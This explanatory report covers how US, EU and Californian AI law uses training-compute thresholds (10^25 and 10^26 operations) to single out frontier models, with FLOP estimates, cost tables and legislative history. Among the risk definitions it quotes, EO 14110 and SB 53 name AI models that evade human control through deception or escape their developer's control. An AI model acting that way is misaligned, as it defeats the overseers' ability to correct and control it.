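# Compute thresholds in frontier AI law: how the United States, the European Union and California count training operations

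## What is training compute, and why do laws use it as a trigger?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, lawmakers have used that number to decide which developers must do extra safety work. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a threshold of 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and required companies training models above it to notify the federal government. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one able to do a wide range of distinct tasks, poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) also uses 10^26. Nearly all existing AI models fall below all three thresholds.

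### A quantity, and the speed that people mistake for it

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, short for floating-point operations. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a practical guide, defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on decimal numbers. "Floating-point" describes how computers store such numbers, as digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second.

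The total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) relates to FLOP per second as distance does to speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Two such chips, with twice the combined speed, reach the same total in half a week. The three thresholds are based on this total.

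The abbreviation "FLOPs" can stand for either unit, which causes confusion, including among lawyers. The law firm WilmerHale's client briefing *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines training compute as the cumulative number of floating-point operations "per second". Read literally, that makes the EU threshold a speed of 10^25 FLOP/s. In July 2024, xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis with a peak speed of roughly 10^20 FLOP/s, so a developer would need a hundred thousand such clusters to reach that threshold. One participant in the online discussion of *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* says readers often mistook his team's training totals for a measure of performance. The American order may have added to the confusion because it also contained a separate reporting rule for computing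 clusters, with a threshold that was a speed.

### Where the operations go

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training is the process of adjusting them, which developers do in several stages.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of broad text and tries to predict each next one, and the training software adjusts the parameters after every batch to reduce the error. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring method rates the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model, and generating that text takes operations before any training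 on it begins. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which gives the student some of the teacher's ability with far fewer operations than the teacher needed.

Pre-training has historically used far more compute than the rest of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. This is one reason they would count only pre-training. Another is that developers, and outsiders who build on their models, fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and counting the compute each time would be a heavy burden for little information.

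The 1% figure is becoming outdated, though. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 for the stages after pre-training. They say they would probably not have anticipated this a year earlier. As that share grows, it matters more which stages a law counts, and the EU's definition covers much more than pre-training.

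### Six operations per parameter per token

A developer can estimate the total training compute of a transformer, the standard design for language models, from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, the model processes text and makes its predictions. For each token, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter.

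The backward pass then traces the prediction error back through the model. It needs two rounds of the same multiply-and-add work: one carries the error signal back to the preceding layer, the other works out how each parameter should change. That makes 4 operations. (Erben and colleagues note that a parameter which the developer keeps frozen costs 4 in all, because the last round drops out.) *Neural Thickets* (2026) and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), two machine-learning papers that need to compare training costs, both use this split of 2 and 4. The sum gives the rule of thumb

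C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025) prints the same formula in the annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens takes C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is six times the EU threshold and 40% below the American and Californian one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model of similar size, has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the same formula corresponds to between 15 and 16 trillion tokens.

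The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For the many newer models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, P should include only the active ones. The formula also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the passage; *ScAn-Bench* includes that work as a separate term. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), an estimate of the carbon emissions from training, puts the multiplier at between 5 and 8 in practice and takes 6 as its baseline. That range puts the example above between 5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, which is still between the two legal thresholds. A model estimated at 9 × 10^25 with a multiplier of 6 could be over the upper threshold, since a multiplier of 8 would put it at 1.2 × 10^26.

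Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token. *Neural Thickets* counts 8 operations per parameter per token for one common method, GRPO, and 14 for another, PPO, because each adds passes through helper models that guide training.

### What a factor of ten buys

The lines at 10^25 and 10^26 look close together on paper. To see the distance in hardware, the Commission's guidelines offer a second formula, C = N × L × H × U: the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times each chip's peak speed, times the fraction of that peak they achieve. Erben and colleagues supply typical values. An H100 peaks near 10^15 FLOP/s at the usual 16-bit precision, language-model training reaches 20% to 60% of peak, and a state-of-the-art run lasts two to four months. At 40% of peak, and at the $1.80 per H100-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the arithmetic comes out like this:

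| | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 6.9 million | 69 million |
| Chips needed for a 90-day run | about 3,200 | about 32,000 |
| Time on 16,384 chips (Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B) | 18 days | about 6 months |
| Rent for the chips | $12.5 million | $125 million |

Heim and Koessler's cost figures are lower, at $7 million and $70 million. These figures imply that the chips run at about 70% of peak, above the range that Erben and colleagues consider normal. Heim and Koessler call the rental price they use rather optimistic, and they leave out staff, experiments and everything after pre-training. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. On that trend, both costs should have fallen noticeably by the end of 2026.

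The compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, the tenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth at the frontier.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler give the fullest explanation of why a regulator worried about dangerous abilities would count arithmetic operations, and it starts from scaling laws. These laws describe an observed pattern in which a model's error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers put more compute into pre-training. Models with lower error tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models tend to have more room for misuse and more people relying on them. Erben and colleagues plot 231 language models and show that larger training runs reach lower error. They also concede that compute is a poor predictor of performance on any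 single task, and that a small amount of additional training can improve particular skills a good deal.

Compute is linked to risk through error and ability, and each link is imperfect. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but argue for using it because regulators can measure it earlier than the alternatives. Testing for dangerous abilities requires a trained model, and counting users requires a released one. Compute can be estimated before training because developers plan before they book tens of thousands of chips, and their plans already contain the numbers needed for the calculation. A government can therefore ask for tighter security before there is a model to steal.

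They also argue that outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm this without seeing the customer's data or design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures reported by developers, and that none has set up an independent technical means of verifying them.

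A high compute threshold also spares university groups and small companies, because the cost of training rises in proportion to compute, at least until falling prices bring that much compute within their reach. It is also harder to evade than a benchmark threshold. A developer who trims compute to stay below the line gets a weaker model, whereas one who wants a particular benchmark score can often adjust the score without changing the model's abilities much. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms will deliver the same ability for less compute, but they class this as ordinary progress and expect it to be gradual. Distillation doesn't fit that description well, because developers can use it deliberately to get the same ability with less compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists it among the ways around a threshold.

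Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should mainly bring a model to the regulator's attention and require its developer to examine it, through notification, testing and risk assessment. The results of that examination, not the operation count, should determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. A few precautions may apply from the start, provided that the developer can drop them if the tests show no need. In general, they think a crude measure should trigger light and provisional duties, and that burdensome and final ones need a better measure. The EU's Digital Services Act treats online platforms similarly: a platform that reaches 45 million monthly users in the Union counts as "very large" and must assess its risks, without any finding that it has done harm. Heim and Koessler would leave harms that do not depend on a model's size, such as copyright infringement or biased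 hiring, to rules that ignore compute.

Regulators and industry both see training compute as an imperfect measure. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" but the most appropriate approach for now, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a note from the law firm Slaughter and May. *Measuring Training Compute*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, treats it as a stopgap until direct measures of ability mature. Some advocates would use it for much more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds as part of a "pause button" for AI development, which is a severe consequence to base on such a rough measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts thresholds as a useful pre-screen but points out that they ignore the compute a model uses after training, even though extra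 computation on each question can make up for a smaller training run.

Two of the three rules are still in force. President Trump revoked the US executive order in January 2025. The EU's duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, according to its guidelines. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) discussed how California should implement SB 53, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) listed it as current law while noting that a federal litigation task force is targeting California's AI laws.

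| Rule | Trigger | What crossing it sets off | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notice to the federal government, with reports on security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
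| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |

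## Where does the US figure of 10^26 come from, and where is it law today?

Executive Order 14110 introduced the figure of 10^26 operations into American rules as a placeholder. The order was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), starting at page 75191 of volume 88. Its definitions identify the models that worried the Biden administration by their capabilities. Its reporting section directs the Department of Commerce to write technical criteria for finding those models and sets 10^26 as the threshold until the criteria exist. Commerce never finished the criteria, and no federal reporting rule in force today uses the number. California has made it law, New York has enacted it with effect from January 2027, and a bill in Congress relies on it.

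### A definition by danger

Section 3(k) of the order defines a "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" means having both civilian and military applications. The model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

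Safeguards do not affect the classification. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents but the knowledge remains, the model still meets the definition.

A developer can count parameters, but the rest of this definition is hard to apply because it specifies no test of dangerous ability and no score at which performance becomes "high". The reporting duty in section 4.2(a) also covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, before there was any model to test.

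### The number that stood in for it

Section 4.2(b) dealt with the problem by delegation. The Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, was to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting, and to update them regularly. Until then, the Secretary had to require reports for:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations;
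- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if its machines stood in a single data centre and a network of over 100 gigabits per second joined them.

The order gives no derivation for any of these figures, and the 10^26 threshold matches the definition in section 3(k) only loosely. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens). Such a model is large enough for section 3(k) and would meet the whole definition if it had dangerous abilities, but its developer would have had nothing to report, because its training took only about 1/37 of the threshold number of operations. A model above 10^26 had to be reported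 whether or not anyone had shown it to be dangerous.

The threshold for biological models is 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. On the assumptions behind the previous section's cost table, that much compute costs about $125,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Presumably the drafters thought that a narrow model of genes or proteins could help a weapons-maker even at a size that would be very small for a chatbot.

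The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. At its theoretical peak, a cluster of that size would complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days, and at 40% of peak in about 29 days. Under the cluster rule, the government therefore learned who owned machines that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month.

Section 4.2(c) also used 10^26, for foreign customers of American cloud companies. It directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring these companies to report any foreign person who trained a large model on their machines. The interim test here combined the two measures, covering a model only if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the speed and networking conditions.

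The domestic reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information from industry to assess its capacity to support national defence. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs both industrial surveys and export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified. For almost a year, federal law required the developers of the largest models to report, and the interim thresholds determined which developers those were.

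### What Commerce proposed to put in its place

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting system in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (89 Fed. Reg. 73612). The order had invited Commerce to replace the placeholder with its own criteria, but BIS kept 10^26. BIS thought the rule would spare small businesses because the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the model or cluster thresholds, and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if all 15 reported.

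The order applied the 10^26 threshold to the computing power used to train a model. The proposal's operative text instead applied it to "any AI model training run", so a developer who split the work into two runs of 6 × 10^25 could have argued that neither qualified. BIS could have countered with the proposal's broad definition of a training run, which covered any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning.

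The words "any AI model" covered more than dual-use foundation models. BIS referred to training runs for those models in the explanatory part of the document, but the regulation itself had no such limit, so a company training an enormous video generator or driving system would have had to notify BIS. The section 3(k) definition, whose capability test was supposed to identify the models, instead governed the questions that BIS would send after a notification.

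BIS also specified details of measurement that other lawmakers have mostly not addressed. A note said that one multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Otherwise a developer could count it as one and use twice as much computation before reporting. For clusters, BIS raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some slower installations. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so clusters spread over several sites would have been included. It specified speed "without sparsity" because chip-makers also advertise a higher figure for calculations that skip zeros. Models trained on biological data were to have a separate survey, still with a threshold of 10^23 operations.

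The duty would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (with their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It would not have applied to a French company training a model in France. Covered persons would have had to report to BIS each quarter, including on training runs planned for the following six months.

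The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and BIS never issued a final rule. On 20 January 2025 President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, vol. 90, p. 8741, 2025), which directed officials to review agency actions under the Biden order and suspend or undo any that conflicted with the new policy.

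The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, which BIS had relied on along with the order. A later president could therefore give a similar instruction without new legislation, provided the Act's information-gathering power was still in force.

### The export rule that outlived the order

One federal use of 10^26 was based on a different statute and survived the revocation. A week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (90 Fed. Reg. 4544, 15 January 2025). The rule restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights, the numerical parameters produced by training. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model, so exporting the weights in effect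 exports the model.

The weights had their own entry on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods and technology that may need an export licence. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* gives its number as 4E091. The threshold was 10^26 training operations. The entry exempted models with published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, since a licence requirement achieves little when a foreign buyer can download something better. This second exemption meant the effective threshold could rise over time while the figure in the rule stayed the same.

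For most of the next two years, it was hard to tell whether this rule was still law. Akin Gump's headline described BIS as rescinding it in May 2025, but *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, shows that the rescission was incomplete. Commerce had issued two versions of its press release, with the department "announcing" a rescission on the web page and "initiating" one in the PDF. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations in the meantime.

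In May 2025, BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. GAO concluded in its decision of 12 May 2026 that this blanket non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The planned rescission was not yet a final action that Congress could review.

BIS had already tried once to complete the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came in November, in an interim final rule mainly about foreign companies' remote use of American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the rescission last among the changes in that rule. Morrison Foerster's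 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the interim final rule was published and took effect on 19 November 2026. Its Federal Register citation is volume 91, page 74970, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter.

The diffusion rule stood in the federal regulations for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the new rule rescinds the regulations that implemented it. On a plain reading, those include the entry for model weights. The new rule is an interim final rule, so it binds immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

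The November rule contains a compute threshold, but it measures installed capacity. The rule requires a licence for covered chips bound for a data centre that will give companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates that to about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS is trying to stop Chinese firms from renting restricted hardware abroad, and it sets the threshold well below the capacity a frontier training run needs.

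Elsewhere, the federal government has gone back to defining models by what they can do. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, asks companies to give the government early access to "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service, the order does not define that term and directs agencies to do so through classified tests of cyber capability. Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department a similar task in 2023, but the new order sets no interim compute threshold and participation is voluntary.

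### California's first attempt

California's legislature adopted the federal figure while the Biden order was still in force. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, defined a "covered model" as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and more than $100 million of computing power. The cost was the developer's reasonable assessment, based on average cloud prices when training began. A parallel test applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model.

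At the 2024 price of $1.80 per H100-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million, so the two tests covered nearly the same models. Once the price fell below about $1.44 an hour, a run of exactly 10^26 operations would have cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer have covered it. As chips grew cheaper, the cost test would have determined which models were covered, and the number of operations needed to trigger the law would have risen without any amendment.

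Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025 that compute was the most attractive of the cost-based measures but worked best combined with others.

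Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. His objection to the first bill applies to the second as well, since SB 53 also ignores small models and the setting in which a model is used. But SB 53 imposes different duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and it would have let the state sue. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, the kind of light duty that Heim and Koessler would attach to a crude measure.

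### SB 53, clause by clause

The definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. Subdivision (f) defines a **foundation model** as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model must meet all three conditions, so a weather model trained with 10^27 operations could remain outside the law because it was not designed for general output. Unlike the federal definition, California's does not mention self-supervision, a minimum number of parameters, or danger.

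The dangers reappear in subdivision (c), which defines "catastrophic risk". The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user, where one incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. These correspond to the three examples in Executive Order 14110. The order used them to help decide which models counted, while SB 53 uses them to describe what a developer already covered by the law has to look for. The state therefore does not have to prove that a model is dangerous before the law applies to it.

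Subdivision (i) defines a **frontier model** as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations matters because chips can do some of the arithmetic of training with whole numbers, which a count of floating-point operations alone would miss. The same subdivision adds later fine-tuning and similar changes to the total. It has no equivalent of BIS's note on multiply-and-add operations, so developers have to rely on industry convention to know that each one counts as two.

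Subdivision (h) defines a **frontier developer** as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", on condition that the person "has used, or intends to use" at least enough computing power to meet the 10^26 specification. The wording is awkward because a frontier model is one that "was trained" above the threshold. No such model exists on the first day of a run, so on a strict reading nobody could have begun to train one. The words "intends to use" address this by including computing power the developer plans to use. A developer who starts a run budgeted at 1.5 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day, months before the total passes the threshold.

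However, intention matters only once training has begun, so a company that has a budget and a signed contract for the chips is outside the definition until it starts. BIS's proposal would have required the same company to give notice up to six months before training. Intent is also hard to prove, because the evidence is mostly in the developer's own planning documents. A company that plans a run just below the threshold but exceeds it becomes a frontier developer only at that point.

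The condition also ties the computing power to the person who uses it. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with a thousandth of the original compute has not used 10^26 operations and, on the most natural reading, is not a frontier developer. The clause that adds later fine-tuning to a model's total complicates that reading.

A **large frontier developer**, under subdivision (j), is a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are persons that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it. Revenue from any business counts, so a small AI laboratory inside a retail group is large if the group is. The test also runs a year behind, which means that a company passing $500 million for the first time in 2026 becomes large in 2027. Applied to invented cases,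 the definitions give these results:

| Case | Frontier developer? | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with $80 million in revenue starts a run planned at 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes, from the start of the run | No |
| A company with $2 billion in revenue trains its biggest model with 9 × 10^25 and plans nothing larger | No | No |
| A start-up with $10 million in revenue, controlled by a group with $40 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
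| A company with $2 billion in revenue has booked chips for a run of 3 × 10^26 but has not begun | No | No |
| A company with $2 billion in revenue plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 and abandons it at 4 × 10^25 | Yes while the plan stood, unclear afterwards | The same |

SB 53 started in January 2025 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener added transparency duties for developers of models above the compute threshold. Amendments in September narrowed the bill. They dropped a requirement for independent audits and added a revenue test, which reserved the heaviest duties, chiefly the published safety framework, for companies with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers kept lighter duties.

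Tests based on revenue and training cost cover different companies. A well-funded start-up that spends $250 million on a training run and has almost no revenue would have been subject to all of SB 1047. Under SB 53 it is a frontier developer with the lighter duties, although its model may be as capable as any a larger company has trained. The case for the revenue test is administrative, since it puts the paperwork on companies that can afford compliance staff and uses a figure accountants already calculate.

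### Other states, and Congress

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislative leaders. The amended act closely follows California's law, with thresholds of 10^26 operations for the model and $500 million in revenue for a large developer. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same class of model.

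Utah considered the same threshold but did not enact it. HB 286 would have applied to developers above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill's sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

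President Trump has also tried to stop state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (90 Fed. Reg. 58499, 2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as "impliedly preempted", meaning that they give way because they conflict with a federal scheme, even though Congress never said so.

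None of this repeals SB 53. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports the argument of Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order does not do so by itself, since displacing a state law takes a statute or a court ruling. But the order can have state laws challenged in court and make them expensive for a state to keep, and California has to consider both. Colorado rewrote its own AI act in May 2026 before any court had ruled on the suits against it, which suggests that a challenge can change a law without a judgment.

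The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would make 10^26 a national threshold. The bill's text, in Rep. Trahan's office's *The FRONTIER Act*, copies California's definitions of foundation model, frontier model and frontier developer almost word for word, but its financial criteria differ. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes tiers that combine revenue with spending, up to a "very large" tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Counting spending as well as revenue would partly address start-ups that spend heavily but earn little, which SB 53 treats lightly.

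As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and RAISE. The word "new" makes it arguable whether the bar covers laws already in force, but a company resisting California's rules would certainly argue that it does. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that turns this clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Someone would then have to decide which law is more protective, which is fairly easy when the definitions match but much harder when one law has stronger audits and the other has faster incident reports.

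Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. An alternative House draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state AI laws for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Trahan would then have to introduce her rewritten version as a new bill.

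## When does the EU treat a model as posing systemic risk?

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in its higher tier, for models with "systemic risk", unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission can also place a model below that figure in the tier. Under SB 53, by contrast, the operation count decides whether a foundation model is a frontier model, and a developer whose model turns out to be weak has no procedure for contesting the classification.

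The Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are based. All providers must prepare technical documentation for the authorities, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the rules, developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk.

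### Two ways into the tier

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. By then the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted on 29 May 2026 according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), had changed other parts of the Act but not Article 51.

**Capability.** The model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Article 51 calls for technical tools to evaluate this, including indicators and benchmarks. It then adds the shortcut that made the Act famous among AI developers: the law presumes that a model has such capabilities when the cumulative compute used for its training is greater than 10^25 FLOP. ("Cumulative" takes in more than pre-training, and the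 next section works through how much more.)

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its operation count, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model that meets the capability condition.

Under the law, the operation count is one of several ways to show high-impact capabilities, but in practice it is almost the only one available, because the other tools did not exist when the duties began. The Commission is supposed to specify those tools in delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under a power given by the main law. As of July 2025, it had adopted none. In its questions and answers, the Commission calls the capability condition the "compute threshold condition".

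This leaves the duty to notify unclear for a strong model trained with relatively few operations. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and, because its data is excellent, the model performs as well as the leading ones. The model meets the capability condition as Article 51 words it, and Article 52, read alone, then requires the company to notify the Commission. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines say that, until it adopts a delegated act, the duty arises only when a model passes 10^25 FLOP or when a company makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The company could reasonably rely on the guidelines and not notify. The Commission would then have to find and designate the model on its own.

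### Designation, for what a model can do or how far it reaches

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the European Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the Act's enforcement. Either way, it must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which it can amend by delegated act.

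<!-- EDITOR: the list of Annex XIII criteria, each marked as capability or reach, belongs here; official text still to be supplied -->

The phrase "capabilities or an impact" in Article 51 covers two kinds of model. One is as capable as the leading models although its developer used less compute, as in the example above. The other matters because people and businesses use it widely. Compute is somewhat related to capability, through the scaling laws described earlier, but it does not indicate how widely a model is used. A mid-sized model built into the software of most European offices could have far more influence than a larger one with few customers.

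It is less clear whether reach alone would be enough, because the text gives some support to both answers. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the Union market because of their reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The provider of a popular but mediocre model would presumably argue that it has no high-impact capabilities and so cannot pose a systemic risk. The Commission could reply that Article 51 mentions impact separately from capabilities, and that the word "impact" would be pointless if every designated model had to be at the frontier.

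The Commission may also designate a model when it finds that the provider should have notified it and did not. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the capability condition, whereas after a designation under Annex XIII they begin when the Commission informs the provider. The Commission may also fine the provider for failing to notify. Without the earlier start date, a provider could postpone its duties for months by not notifying the Commission.

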